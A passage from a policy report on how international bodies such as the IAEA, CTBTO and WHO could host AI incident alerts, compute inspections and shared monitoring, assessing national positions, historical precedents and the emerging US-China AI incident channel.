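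To protect its sovereignty, China would probably insist on choosing which sites inspectors could visit and on excluding military ones, as WAICO already excludes military AI. It would also want to limit what inspectors could copy. Chatham House cites a Financial Times report that Chinese agencies have discussed with Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu whether foreigners should still be able to download the companies' models. The government is starting to guard these models more closely and will not want inspectors to learn how the companies trained them.

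**Export controls** would be harder to settle. The 2025 action plan calls for the removal of "technology barriers", and in Shanghai Xi criticized the "overstretching" of national security in AI, according to India's World's *China’s WAICO and the Contest to Shape the Global AI Order*. A count of the chips in Chinese data centres, like a count in Taiwan, would help Washington enforce its export controls, so China could reasonably refuse to take part. In exchange for inspections, it might demand access to more chips, or at least a rule against using the inventories for trade enforcement, though such a rule would be hard to enforce.

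China's record at the WHO suggests that it likes to gain influence without paying as much as the United States used to. It might agree to pay the same share as the United States for a small AI programme, because equality would bring some prestige.

China would not compromise on Taiwan's status. Any host would have to list Taiwan as part of China or leave it out, and the IAEA's "Taiwan, China" formula is probably the most Beijing would tolerate.

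These terms leave room for incident alerts, which China's declared policy already favours. But its reports may not be prompt or honest. China was bound by the WHO's outbreak rules in December 2019, yet its early reports on COVID-19 left out much that other governments needed to know.

### Russia

Russia was a founding signatory of WAICO but has so little AI compute that most AI oversight functions could work without it. Its ability to block decisions matters more. It has a veto in the UN Security Council and a near-permanent seat on the IAEA's Board, where it opposed the same six Iran resolutions as China.

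At the Security Council's first debate on AI, in July 2023, Russia questioned whether the Council should discuss the subject and preferred expert discussion in specialised forums. That position would allow a technical agency, but not one that reported violations to the Council. Russia kept its CTBTO stations running after it withdrew its ratification of the test-ban treaty, so it might tolerate some shared AI monitoring if the United States accepted the same. Russia would have few large data centres to expose and could learn about other countries'.

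### Europe

The remaining AI powers cannot replace American and Chinese compute, but they could supply a host with money, staff, votes and incident reports. Nearly all of them signed the Bletchley Declaration of November 2023, as did the United States and China. The signatories promised to cooperate on AI risks "through existing international fora and other relevant initiatives". This is the widest support that existing bodies have received, although the declaration is not binding and assigns no tasks to specific bodies.

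The European Union has gone furthest in accepting binding rules. On 15 May 2026 it ratified an AI convention drawn up by the Council of Europe, a human rights organization separate from the EU. The convention requires governments to protect human rights, democracy and the rule of law when they use AI. It leaves oversight to national bodies and exempts national security, so it does not require its parties to accept foreign inspections.

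The EU could nevertheless contribute a lot to an alert system. Its AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models, including American developers that sell in Europe, to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office. The AI Office could pass some of these reports to a host even if the US government sent nothing. It would need rules for confidential information, though, and American companies might object.

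The EU's own inspectors check civilian nuclear material under the Euratom treaty and work alongside the IAEA's. European governments would probably want a similar partnership for AI inspections, partly to protect trade secrets. They also support a UN role, having voted in February 2026 for the scientific panel that the United States opposed. Stokel-Walker reports that France and Huawei both back an ITU group on verifying the identity of AI agents. Rivalry with China therefore does not rule out technical work inside a UN agency.

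Countries can also belong to more than one of these groups. Georgia signed the European convention in 2024, according to the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, and became a WAICO signatory in 2026.

**The United Kingdom** also signed the convention, according to *Western Powers Sign AI Treaty*. It chaired the Security Council's first AI debate and hosted the Bletchley summit, but it created a national institute to test models. In another commentary, Chatham House suggests that Britain could bring middle powers together on common technical rules. It cites Britain's strong safety research, its membership of Pax Silica (the American supply-chain partnership) and its ability to talk to both Washington and Beijing. The think tank's suggestion is not government policy, and Britain has taken no known position on AI work at the three agencies.

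### Japan and South Korea

Japan has already helped give an AI task to an existing organization, the OECD. While Japan chaired the G7 in 2023, the group agreed on a voluntary code of conduct for developers of advanced AI. Since February 2025 the OECD has collected and published companies' reports on how they follow the code. This is a modest precedent for hosting AI oversight with existing staff and no new treaty. But companies decide whether to report, nobody inspects them, and China is not an OECD member. Japan also signed the European convention in February 2025.

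South Korea chaired the Security Council's September 2025 debate on AI, where the White House's Michael Kratsios rejected global governance of AI. Its government also supports the ITU group on AI agents. So it clearly accepts that the UN should discuss AI security and that a UN agency may write standards. An agency counting AI chips would need to monitor South Korea's memory factories, but the government has no known position on allowing this. Samsung and SK Hynix would want to keep their production figures secret, so the government would have to compel them to share the figures or offer them something in return.

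### India and the Gulf states

India and the United Arab Emirates have not signed the WAICO agreement. Both belong to BRICS, a group of large developing economies whose leaders called in July 2025 for AI governance with the UN at its core. India sent only a delegation led by a joint secretary, a fairly senior civil servant, to the Shanghai conference, according to India's World, which attributes the decision partly to distrust of China. India supports the UN but does not want a Chinese-led substitute for it.

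India would probably be wary of inspections, since it keeps some nuclear sites closed to the IAEA. It would be more likely to join a voluntary alert system, especially one that gave it equal standing with China.

The UAE has accepted strict inspections before to obtain American technology. In a 2009 nuclear agreement with the United States, it gave up enriching uranium and accepted the IAEA's more intrusive checks. It now needs American export licences for the chips in its large AI campus. If Washington made inspection a condition of those licences, the UAE would probably agree. The United States has shown no interest in doing that, and the UAE has little reason to volunteer.

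Saudi Arabia hosts an AI ethics centre in Riyadh under UNESCO's auspices. In September 2026 it supported the G20 statement on keeping national sovereignty in technology governance, as did India, Japan and South Korea. It has been slower than the UAE to accept nuclear inspections. Until the end of 2024 it used an exemption for countries with little nuclear material, which spared it most routine checks. Like India, it is outside the test ban treaty, so it would need a separate agreement to take part in AI work at the CTBTO.

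All these governments have a reason to want a shared source of information about American AI. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department briefly cut off foreign users, including those in allied countries, from two of Anthropic's most advanced models. A common alert system would not have restored their access, but their governments might have learned from it what danger the US saw. At the UN's Global Dialogue the following month, Costa Rica suggested that countries agree by 2027 on shared terms and compatible incident reports, according to Chatham House. This would be a realistic start for governments that do not want to choose between the US and China.

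### Positions and likely answers

None of these governments is known to have said whether it would accept AI work at the IAEA, the CTBTO or the WHO. The last three columns are therefore inferred from each government's conduct, and "no evidence" means that its conduct is too little to support an inference.

| Government | Declared position | Relevant conduct | IAEA | CTBTO | WHO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
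| China | UN as main channel, with respect for sovereignty | Founded WAICO; opposes Board majorities | Limited technical checks at most; no Board rulings | Perhaps shared readings, if the US takes part | Probably yes to alerts |
| Russia | Expert forums, not the Security Council | Joined WAICO; kept its CTBTO stations | No to Board rulings | Perhaps, on the same terms as the US | No evidence |
| European Union and members | Binding convention with national oversight; support for the UN panel | AI Act; joint nuclear inspections with the IAEA | Probably yes, alongside EU inspectors | Perhaps shared readings | Probably yes to alerts |
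| United Kingdom | Same convention; Security Council debate | National testing institute; Pax Silica | No evidence | No evidence | No evidence |
| Japan | OECD role in company reporting | Signed the European convention | No evidence on inspections | No evidence | No evidence |
| South Korea | UN debate on AI security; ITU standards | Supports an ITU group on AI agents | No evidence on factories | No evidence | No evidence |
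| India | UN at the core | Stayed out of WAICO and the test ban treaty | Unlikely to accept broad inspections | Only under a separate agreement | Perhaps voluntary alerts |
| United Arab Emirates | UN at the core | Accepted strict nuclear checks; relies on US chips | Probably yes, if Washington asked | No evidence | No evidence |
| Saudi Arabia | National sovereignty; UNESCO-backed ethics centre | Slow to accept nuclear checks; outside the test ban treaty | Probably reluctant | Only under a separate agreement | No evidence |

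## Running an AI function when a major power stays outside

Governments planning an AI function need to know how it would work if Washington or Beijing refused to join, or joined and later left. They could choose among four arrangements:

- **Full hosting.** An existing agency adds the work to its own tasks, under its usual governing body and budget.
- **A separate agreement.** Governments sign their own agreement on AI and hire an agency's inspectors or data centre for specific jobs.
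- **A direct arrangement.** The United States and China deal with each other without any agency.
- **A new body.** Governments found an organization for AI and choose its members, powers and voting rules.

### Full hosting

An agency that takes on a task fully can pay for it from regular dues and share the results with every member. Governments have also already granted its inspectors legal immunities when they travel. Smaller countries would gain the most, because they would have a vote on a technology they mostly import.

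However, members that dislike the AI work would also have a vote. A government could refuse to take part in it, keep its seat in the agency and oppose the AI budget every year. Under full hosting, a major power that stays in the agency as an opponent could do more harm than one that is absent.

### New bodies that began without everyone

The Chemical Weapons Convention could enter into force after any 65 states had ratified it. Hungary became the 65th in October 1996, before either the United States or Russia had ratified, so the convention was due to take effect in April 1997 whether or not they joined. If the United States had stayed out, it would have had no seat on the new organization's executive council, Americans could not have worked as inspectors, and American chemical companies would have faced limits on trade with members. The Senate approved the convention five days before it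 took effect, and Russia ratified it in November 1997.

A new AI body could start the same way, and WAICO needs only three ratifications. But the chemical treaty put pressure on the United States because its members bought American chemicals. Members of an AI body would have much less to withhold from a country that has most of the world's compute and controls the export of the best chips.

Argentina and Brazil founded a much smaller inspection body in 1991, after both had run secret nuclear programmes. Each country's inspectors check the other's sites. Later that year the two countries and their joint agency signed an agreement with the IAEA, which added its own inspections. The United States and China could likewise start with a joint inspectorate in which no third country votes, and bring in outsiders later. But Argentina and Brazil had already decided to end their nuclear rivalry, while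 the United States and China are still racing each other in AI.

### The Iran deal as a contract for inspectors

The 2015 Iran nuclear deal is the best-tested example of a separate agreement that uses an agency's staff. Its parties (Iran, the United States, China, Russia, Britain, France, Germany and the European Union) wrote the inspectors' tasks into the deal, and the UN Security Council then asked the IAEA to carry them out. In August 2015 the IAEA's Board of Governors authorised the work, provided that money was available. The agency estimated the cost at about €9.2 million a year. Members at first covered all of it with voluntary contributions and later moved part of it to the regular budget.

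Iran accepted much more than ordinary safeguards. Instruments measured the level of enrichment continuously, and inspectors could monitor centrifuge workshops for 20 years and uranium ore concentrate for 25. If Iran refused access to a suspicious site, a commission of the eight parties could settle the dispute with five votes, and the procedure could take no more than 24 days. The United States, the three European countries and the EU had five votes between them, so Iran, Russia and China could not block access even if they voted together.

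After Trump took the United States out of the Iran nuclear deal in May 2018, IAEA inspectors continued for about a year to report that Iran was keeping to the main limits. From July 2019 Iran exceeded the limits step by step, and the inspectors reported that too. In February 2021 Iran stopped applying the deal's extra monitoring measures and withheld the recordings from the agency's cameras. In June 2022 it had 27 cameras removed. Little of the special monitoring was left when the old UN sanctions returned in September 2025.

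The service outlasted the American exit by almost three years. It could continue because the United States was not the country under inspection and still wanted to know what Iran was doing. In an AI agreement, the United States and China would both be under inspection. If either left, the instruments on its territory would probably stop at once, and the other country would soon want the instruments on its own territory switched off.

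The Iran deal also shows the value of separating measurement from judgement. The parties handled disputes over access in their own commission, and the inspectors supplied facts that both supporters and opponents of the deal used.

### The Trilateral Initiative

In September 1996 the United States, Russia and the IAEA began the Trilateral Initiative to prepare for inspections of some of the two countries' most secret material. The agency was to inspect plutonium and uranium from dismantled weapons so that neither country could quietly use it in new ones.

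The difficulty was that the material's shape, mass and composition could reveal how a weapon worked. The two governments did not want to share this with each other, and the NPT forbids them to help other countries build weapons, while the IAEA's inspectors come from all over the world. The engineers' solution was a measuring system with an "information barrier":

1. The host country places a sealed container in the machine.
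2. Detectors measure the radiation, but nobody sees the readings.
3. A computer inside the barrier checks whether the container holds plutonium, whether the plutonium is of weapons grade and whether there is more than an agreed amount.
4. The inspector sees only a green light for yes or a red light for no.

An AI version could test whether a training run had used more than an agreed amount of compute, without revealing the model, the data or the method. Both sides would have to trust the machine, which was also the hardest part of the nuclear work. The host worried that the machine might leak secrets, while the inspectors worried that the host had rigged it to give a passing result. The three parties therefore needed ways for each side to examine the equipment before and after use.

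In September 2002 the three parties announced that the working group had completed its task. They had a model legal agreement and designs for the equipment, but neither government signed the agreement or used the system. The officials who began the work had left office, and George W. Bush and Vladimir Putin had other priorities. The project had also dealt with methods and legal terms, so neither country had promised to submit any particular material, and nobody had settled who would pay for years of inspections.

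Negotiators of an AI agreement could avoid that outcome by agreeing at the start that each country will submit at least one commercial data centre as soon as the equipment passes its tests. The work was still useful, because scientists in several countries went on developing information barriers for checking warheads.

### The American and Chinese incident channel

The United States and China have made the most progress on a direct arrangement. In the spring of 2026 American forces nearly boarded a Chinese ship in the Middle East because an intelligence report wrongly suggested it was carrying material for a nuclear weapons programme. Officials stopped the operation after finding that AI had written at least part of the report, according to TechSpot's *US and China could start warning each other about dangerous AI incidents* (2026).

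CNN revealed the incident on 18 September. Two days later, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met Chinese Vice Premier He Lifeng in New York and proposed that the two countries notify each other of AI incidents that might affect national security. 王智远 (2026) points out in *中美AI具体谈了什么？* how close the dates are, though neither government has linked the two events.

Trump and Xi Jinping adopted the idea at the White House later that week. The American fact sheet, quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), lists three points: a dialogue on the risks and benefits of "super intelligence" (the administration's term for AI), another exchange by November, and an agreement to set up a channel for incidents. The Chinese version in Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) has the same points. This was an advance on their May summit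 in Beijing, when China announced an AI dialogue but Washington issued no matching statement, as Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* noted.

The two governments agreed to create a channel but did not say publicly how it would work, what counts as an incident or how soon one must be reported. 王智远 wrote in late September that China had not named an office to run its side. He thought the main dispute was over who decides whether an incident seriously threatens national security, since China does not want the United States to set the threshold alone.

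Yuyuan Tantian, an account linked to China's state broadcaster, published a commentary on what the November US-China AI talks should settle, reprinted in Wallstreetcn's *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*. It called for a shared scale of risk, a list of reportable incidents, time limits, and consequences for countries that fail to report. It also called for more countries to have a voice, which might eventually give an international agency a role.

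The results since September have been limited. On 10 November, Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, and again described a direct channel for serious incidents (*US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, The Straits Times, 2026). A week later, it was still not public who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert (*U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear*, EconoTimes, 2026).

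Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) mentions no progress on the incident channel. Three days before the meeting, the US Commerce Department had further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese firms rent in other countries. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) reported that the dispute over export controls remained unresolved.

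The formal dialogue may not have met in Shenzhen. On 24 November, Gilad Abiri's Caixin column *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) still described the next round as due that month. Abiri suggested that the round cover what developers must do before they release a system. Trump and Xi are to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

### What a direct channel would need

A hotline is only useful if someone answers, and Chinese officials refused American calls during the dispute over a Chinese balloon in February 2023. According to AsiaOne's *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (2026), Carla Freeman of Johns Hopkins University argues that nobody in the Chinese system wants to talk to the United States until the leadership has decided on a response, which may take days. That could be too slow if an AI agent attacked a power grid, since it could do its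 damage in minutes.

The United States and the Soviet Union agreed in 1987 to create Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers in both capitals. Their staff work around the clock and exchange messages in agreed formats, so officials can send a routine notice without waiting for a political decision. A similar pair of AI centres could first report only the time of an event, the type of system and whether the event was intended, and explain it later.

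*Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, from the think tank IAPS, proposes a coordinating group with subgroups of technical officials, companies and cybersecurity specialists, plus a joint review after each incident. The proposal adapts the format of talks between the U.S. and China on military safety at sea. Regular reviews would give officials on both sides practice at talking to each other before a serious emergency.

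Preparation also matters. The Biden administration held one AI dialogue with China. Ryan Hass of the Washington think tank Brookings calls it "shambolic" in the institution's *From Geneva* (2026) because the two sides arrived with different expectations. The second attempt has at least produced matching public texts. But its first round took place inside the trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026), so a tariff dispute could interrupt the AI talks.

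### Verification and the place of outsiders

*US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026) examines how the United States and China could each check whether the other is keeping its commitments, which an incident channel does not show. The Safe AI Forum, which organizes dialogues on AI safety, published the paper on 24 November. Its twelve authors include researchers from both countries.

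Their first step is to turn a broad goal into a claim that someone can check. "We will develop AI safely" is too vague, but "no training run at this site exceeded the agreed amount of compute" can be tested. They then discuss three complementary approaches to verification: oversight-based, which relies on people examining what a developer does; proof-based, which relies on technical proofs that a claim is true; and infrastructure-based, which relies on the chips and data centres themselves.

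The authors warn that some of the methods are more mature than others and that both countries would need to trust the research behind them. They call for more testing and for work with public authorities and industry, but their abstract doesn't mention a role for the IAEA or any other agency. An agency would probably help most with oversight, because each country might prefer a neutral inspector to its rival's, and least with mathematical proofs that either side could check for itself. It could also keep reference copies of monitoring devices and test whether anyone had altered the ones in use.

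Other proposals also start with the two governments. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) suggests limited exchanges on new threats and testing methods through the official dialogue, with less sensitive subjects left to unofficial talks between experts. The Center for American Progress wanted a joint statement by Trump and Xi as part of a plan to gain time to develop methods of controlling AI. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute make the most demanding proposal. They want Washington and Beijing to head a group of states that limits the size of training runs and forbids dangerous research. This would require at least a separate agreement, and probably a new body.

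R. David Edelman, Hass's guest on the Brookings podcast, found the idea of an "IAEA for AI" powerful and clear, but doubted that international organizations could keep pace with the technology when national governments already struggle to. He expects these organizations to find some role, but expects talks between the United States and China to lead because those two countries have the most to gain and lose. He also pointed out that governments have no monopoly on AI, so an arrangement that excludes companies would miss much of what matters.

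### Incident alerts through the four arrangements

A separate agreement suits alerts best, and the Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident is a close precedent. Governments negotiated it after the Chernobyl reactor exploded in April 1986 and opened it for signature that September. It took effect a month later. The convention requires a state to promptly notify countries that its accident may affect, either directly or through the IAEA, whose main role is to pass the information on.

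An AI convention could work the same way. Each government would name an office that is always open, pay a modest fee for a secure network and require its developers to report to that office. The government of the country where an incident began would decide when to notify, but an agency could ask it about reports from victims. Full hosting would add little except a vote for countries that want one, while a new body would take longer to set up.

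The direct channel could run alongside the convention. Washington and Beijing would keep military incidents between themselves and send everyone else a shorter report when other countries were at risk. The convention's members would lose the earliest warnings about most leading models if the United States stayed out. China's absence would remove the other large source of warnings, and members might learn too late about a fault in a Chinese model already downloaded around the world.

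### Inspections through the four arrangements

Inspections need both the United States and China to take part. China has only about a tenth of the world's AI compute, but its absence could also keep inspectors out of most other sites, because the United States would be unlikely to open its own and accept limits while its main rival did neither. If the United States stayed out, China would have the same reason to refuse.

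Full hosting is the weakest choice here because the United States and China would both object to being judged by a board of other countries. They would more easily accept inspecting each other directly, but each visit would raise fears of spying. Under a separate agreement, they could hire IAEA inspectors, agree on what the instruments may reveal, and settle disputes in a small commission of their own. If both distrusted the IAEA, a new joint agency like the one Argentina and Brazil share could do the same job.

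The AI function would need a firm legal basis, probably a treaty backed by national laws that require companies to admit inspectors. The Iran monitoring shows that specialised inspections need not be expensive, although developing instruments for AI would add to the cost. Equal shares from the United States and China, paid in advance, would be fairest. Third countries could open their sites voluntarily, but inspections there would mostly serve as practice.

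### Shared monitoring through the four arrangements

Shared monitoring can start with a database of public information, because nobody's consent is needed to build one. A few governments could pay for it under a simple agreement, and the United States and China could use it without joining.

To collect readings from inside data centres, both major powers would have to install the same instruments and see the same data. Chip counts would also need Taiwan's cooperation, perhaps on terms like those of its nuclear inspections. A separate agreement whose parties hire a data centre like the CTBTO's would suit this well, because only those parties would receive the readings. If an agency fully hosted the function, all its members might demand the data, including countries that had revealed nothing themselves.

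A direct exchange would be faster to set up, but neither country could be sure the other had not altered its figures. An outside operator could test the instruments and keep an identical record for both. A new body could do that too, but it would have to build a network and a reputation from nothing.

The table shows the arrangement that seems to suit each function best.

| | Incident alerts | Inspection of computing sites | Shared monitoring |
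|---|---|---|---|
| Arrangement | Separate agreement, with a direct channel beside it | Separate agreement that hires inspectors, or a joint agency | Public database first, then a separate agreement for site readings |
| Who must join | Any useful group; ideally both major powers | The United States and China | Anyone for public data; both major powers for site readings |
| Legal basis | A short convention and national reporting laws | A treaty and national access laws | None for public data; a binding agreement for instruments |
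| Who pays | The parties, through modest fees | The United States and China equally, in advance | Volunteers for the database; the parties for instruments |
| Who decides | The reporting government, with questions from the agency | A commission of the parties | Each government interprets the data |
| Lost without the United States | Early warnings about most leading models | Most of the world's compute and China's reason to join | Most site readings; public data remain |
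| Lost without China | Early warnings about Chinese models | A tenth of compute and America's reason to join | The comparison between the two rivals |

### Early signs of failure

Governments often reduce their cooperation before they leave, and an AI agreement could treat each step as a warning.

Late dues are the easiest warning sign to see. One missed payment may only reflect a slow budget process, so the amount and the explanation matter. Two missed payments in a row from the same large contributor, or payment for only some tasks, would be more serious. The parties should publish a quarterly list of who has paid, because annual accounts would reveal the problem too late.

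Withholding data is a stronger sign, especially when it begins just as the data become important. In August 2019 a nuclear accident at a Russian missile test site killed five specialists. Within days several Russian stations in the CTBTO's network stopped sending radiation data, and a senior Russian official said sending such data was voluntary. An AI agreement should require an explanation within hours of any gap and let the operator inspect the instrument. Otherwise a government could hide a training run by claiming a technical fault.

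Bloc voting is harder to interpret, because allies often agree for good reasons and a single split vote proves little. But if the same governments vote together regardless of what inspectors report, on an American site, a Chinese site and an unrelated budget question, they are no longer judging the evidence. Inspected governments will then start to discount findings before they are issued.

Formal notice of withdrawal usually comes last, but it can stay unresolved for years. In March 1993, North Korea gave three months' notice that it would leave the NPT, then suspended the notice one day before it was due to take effect. In January 2003 it revived the notice and claimed it could leave almost at once. An AI agreement could prevent this by requiring a government that suspends its notice to begin the full notice period again if it later decides to leave.

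The parties also need to limit the damage when one part of the arrangement fails. Russia stopped sharing data under the New START nuclear treaty in 2023 but kept notifying the United States of missile launches under a separate 1988 agreement. An AI incident channel should likewise have its own legal text, so that alerts continue during a dispute over inspections.

### Whether to begin without the United States or China

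Critics can reasonably argue that an AI function would be empty if one of the two major powers stayed outside. Its staff would hold meetings, collect fees and inspect the countries that caused the least concern. It could also do some harm by letting governments claim they had dealt with AI while the main developers remained outside. The problem would be worse if members limited their own developers, because they would fall further behind the power that had not joined.

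Supporters can reply that a technical service may become useful long before politics allows full membership. The CTBTO has monitored nuclear tests for decades under a treaty that has never taken effect, and the United States joined the chemical weapons treaty only when it was about to take effect without American membership. A working service would also have trained staff, tested instruments and a record that cautious governments could examine. If an accident suddenly made leaders willing to cooperate, they would not have to build a service from scratch in the following weeks.

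The Trilateral Initiative is a reason not to rely too much on that reply. Its engineers solved much of the technical problem, but their governments still abandoned it. Preparation helps only if leaders later want to use the service, so the early work should either be useful in itself or cost little.

The critics are right about inspections and limits on AI training. An inspectorate that could not enter American and Chinese sites should remain a small research and training project, and no government should accept costly limits on its own developers because of it. Monitoring what chips are doing inside data centres also depends on access to American and Chinese sites.

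The supporters have the better case on incident alerts and public monitoring. A hospital in Kenya could benefit from a warning from Brazil or Japan even if the United States and China had sent nothing. Governments could start such a service with a few dozen members, a small voluntary budget and a standing offer to let both major powers connect their own channel later.
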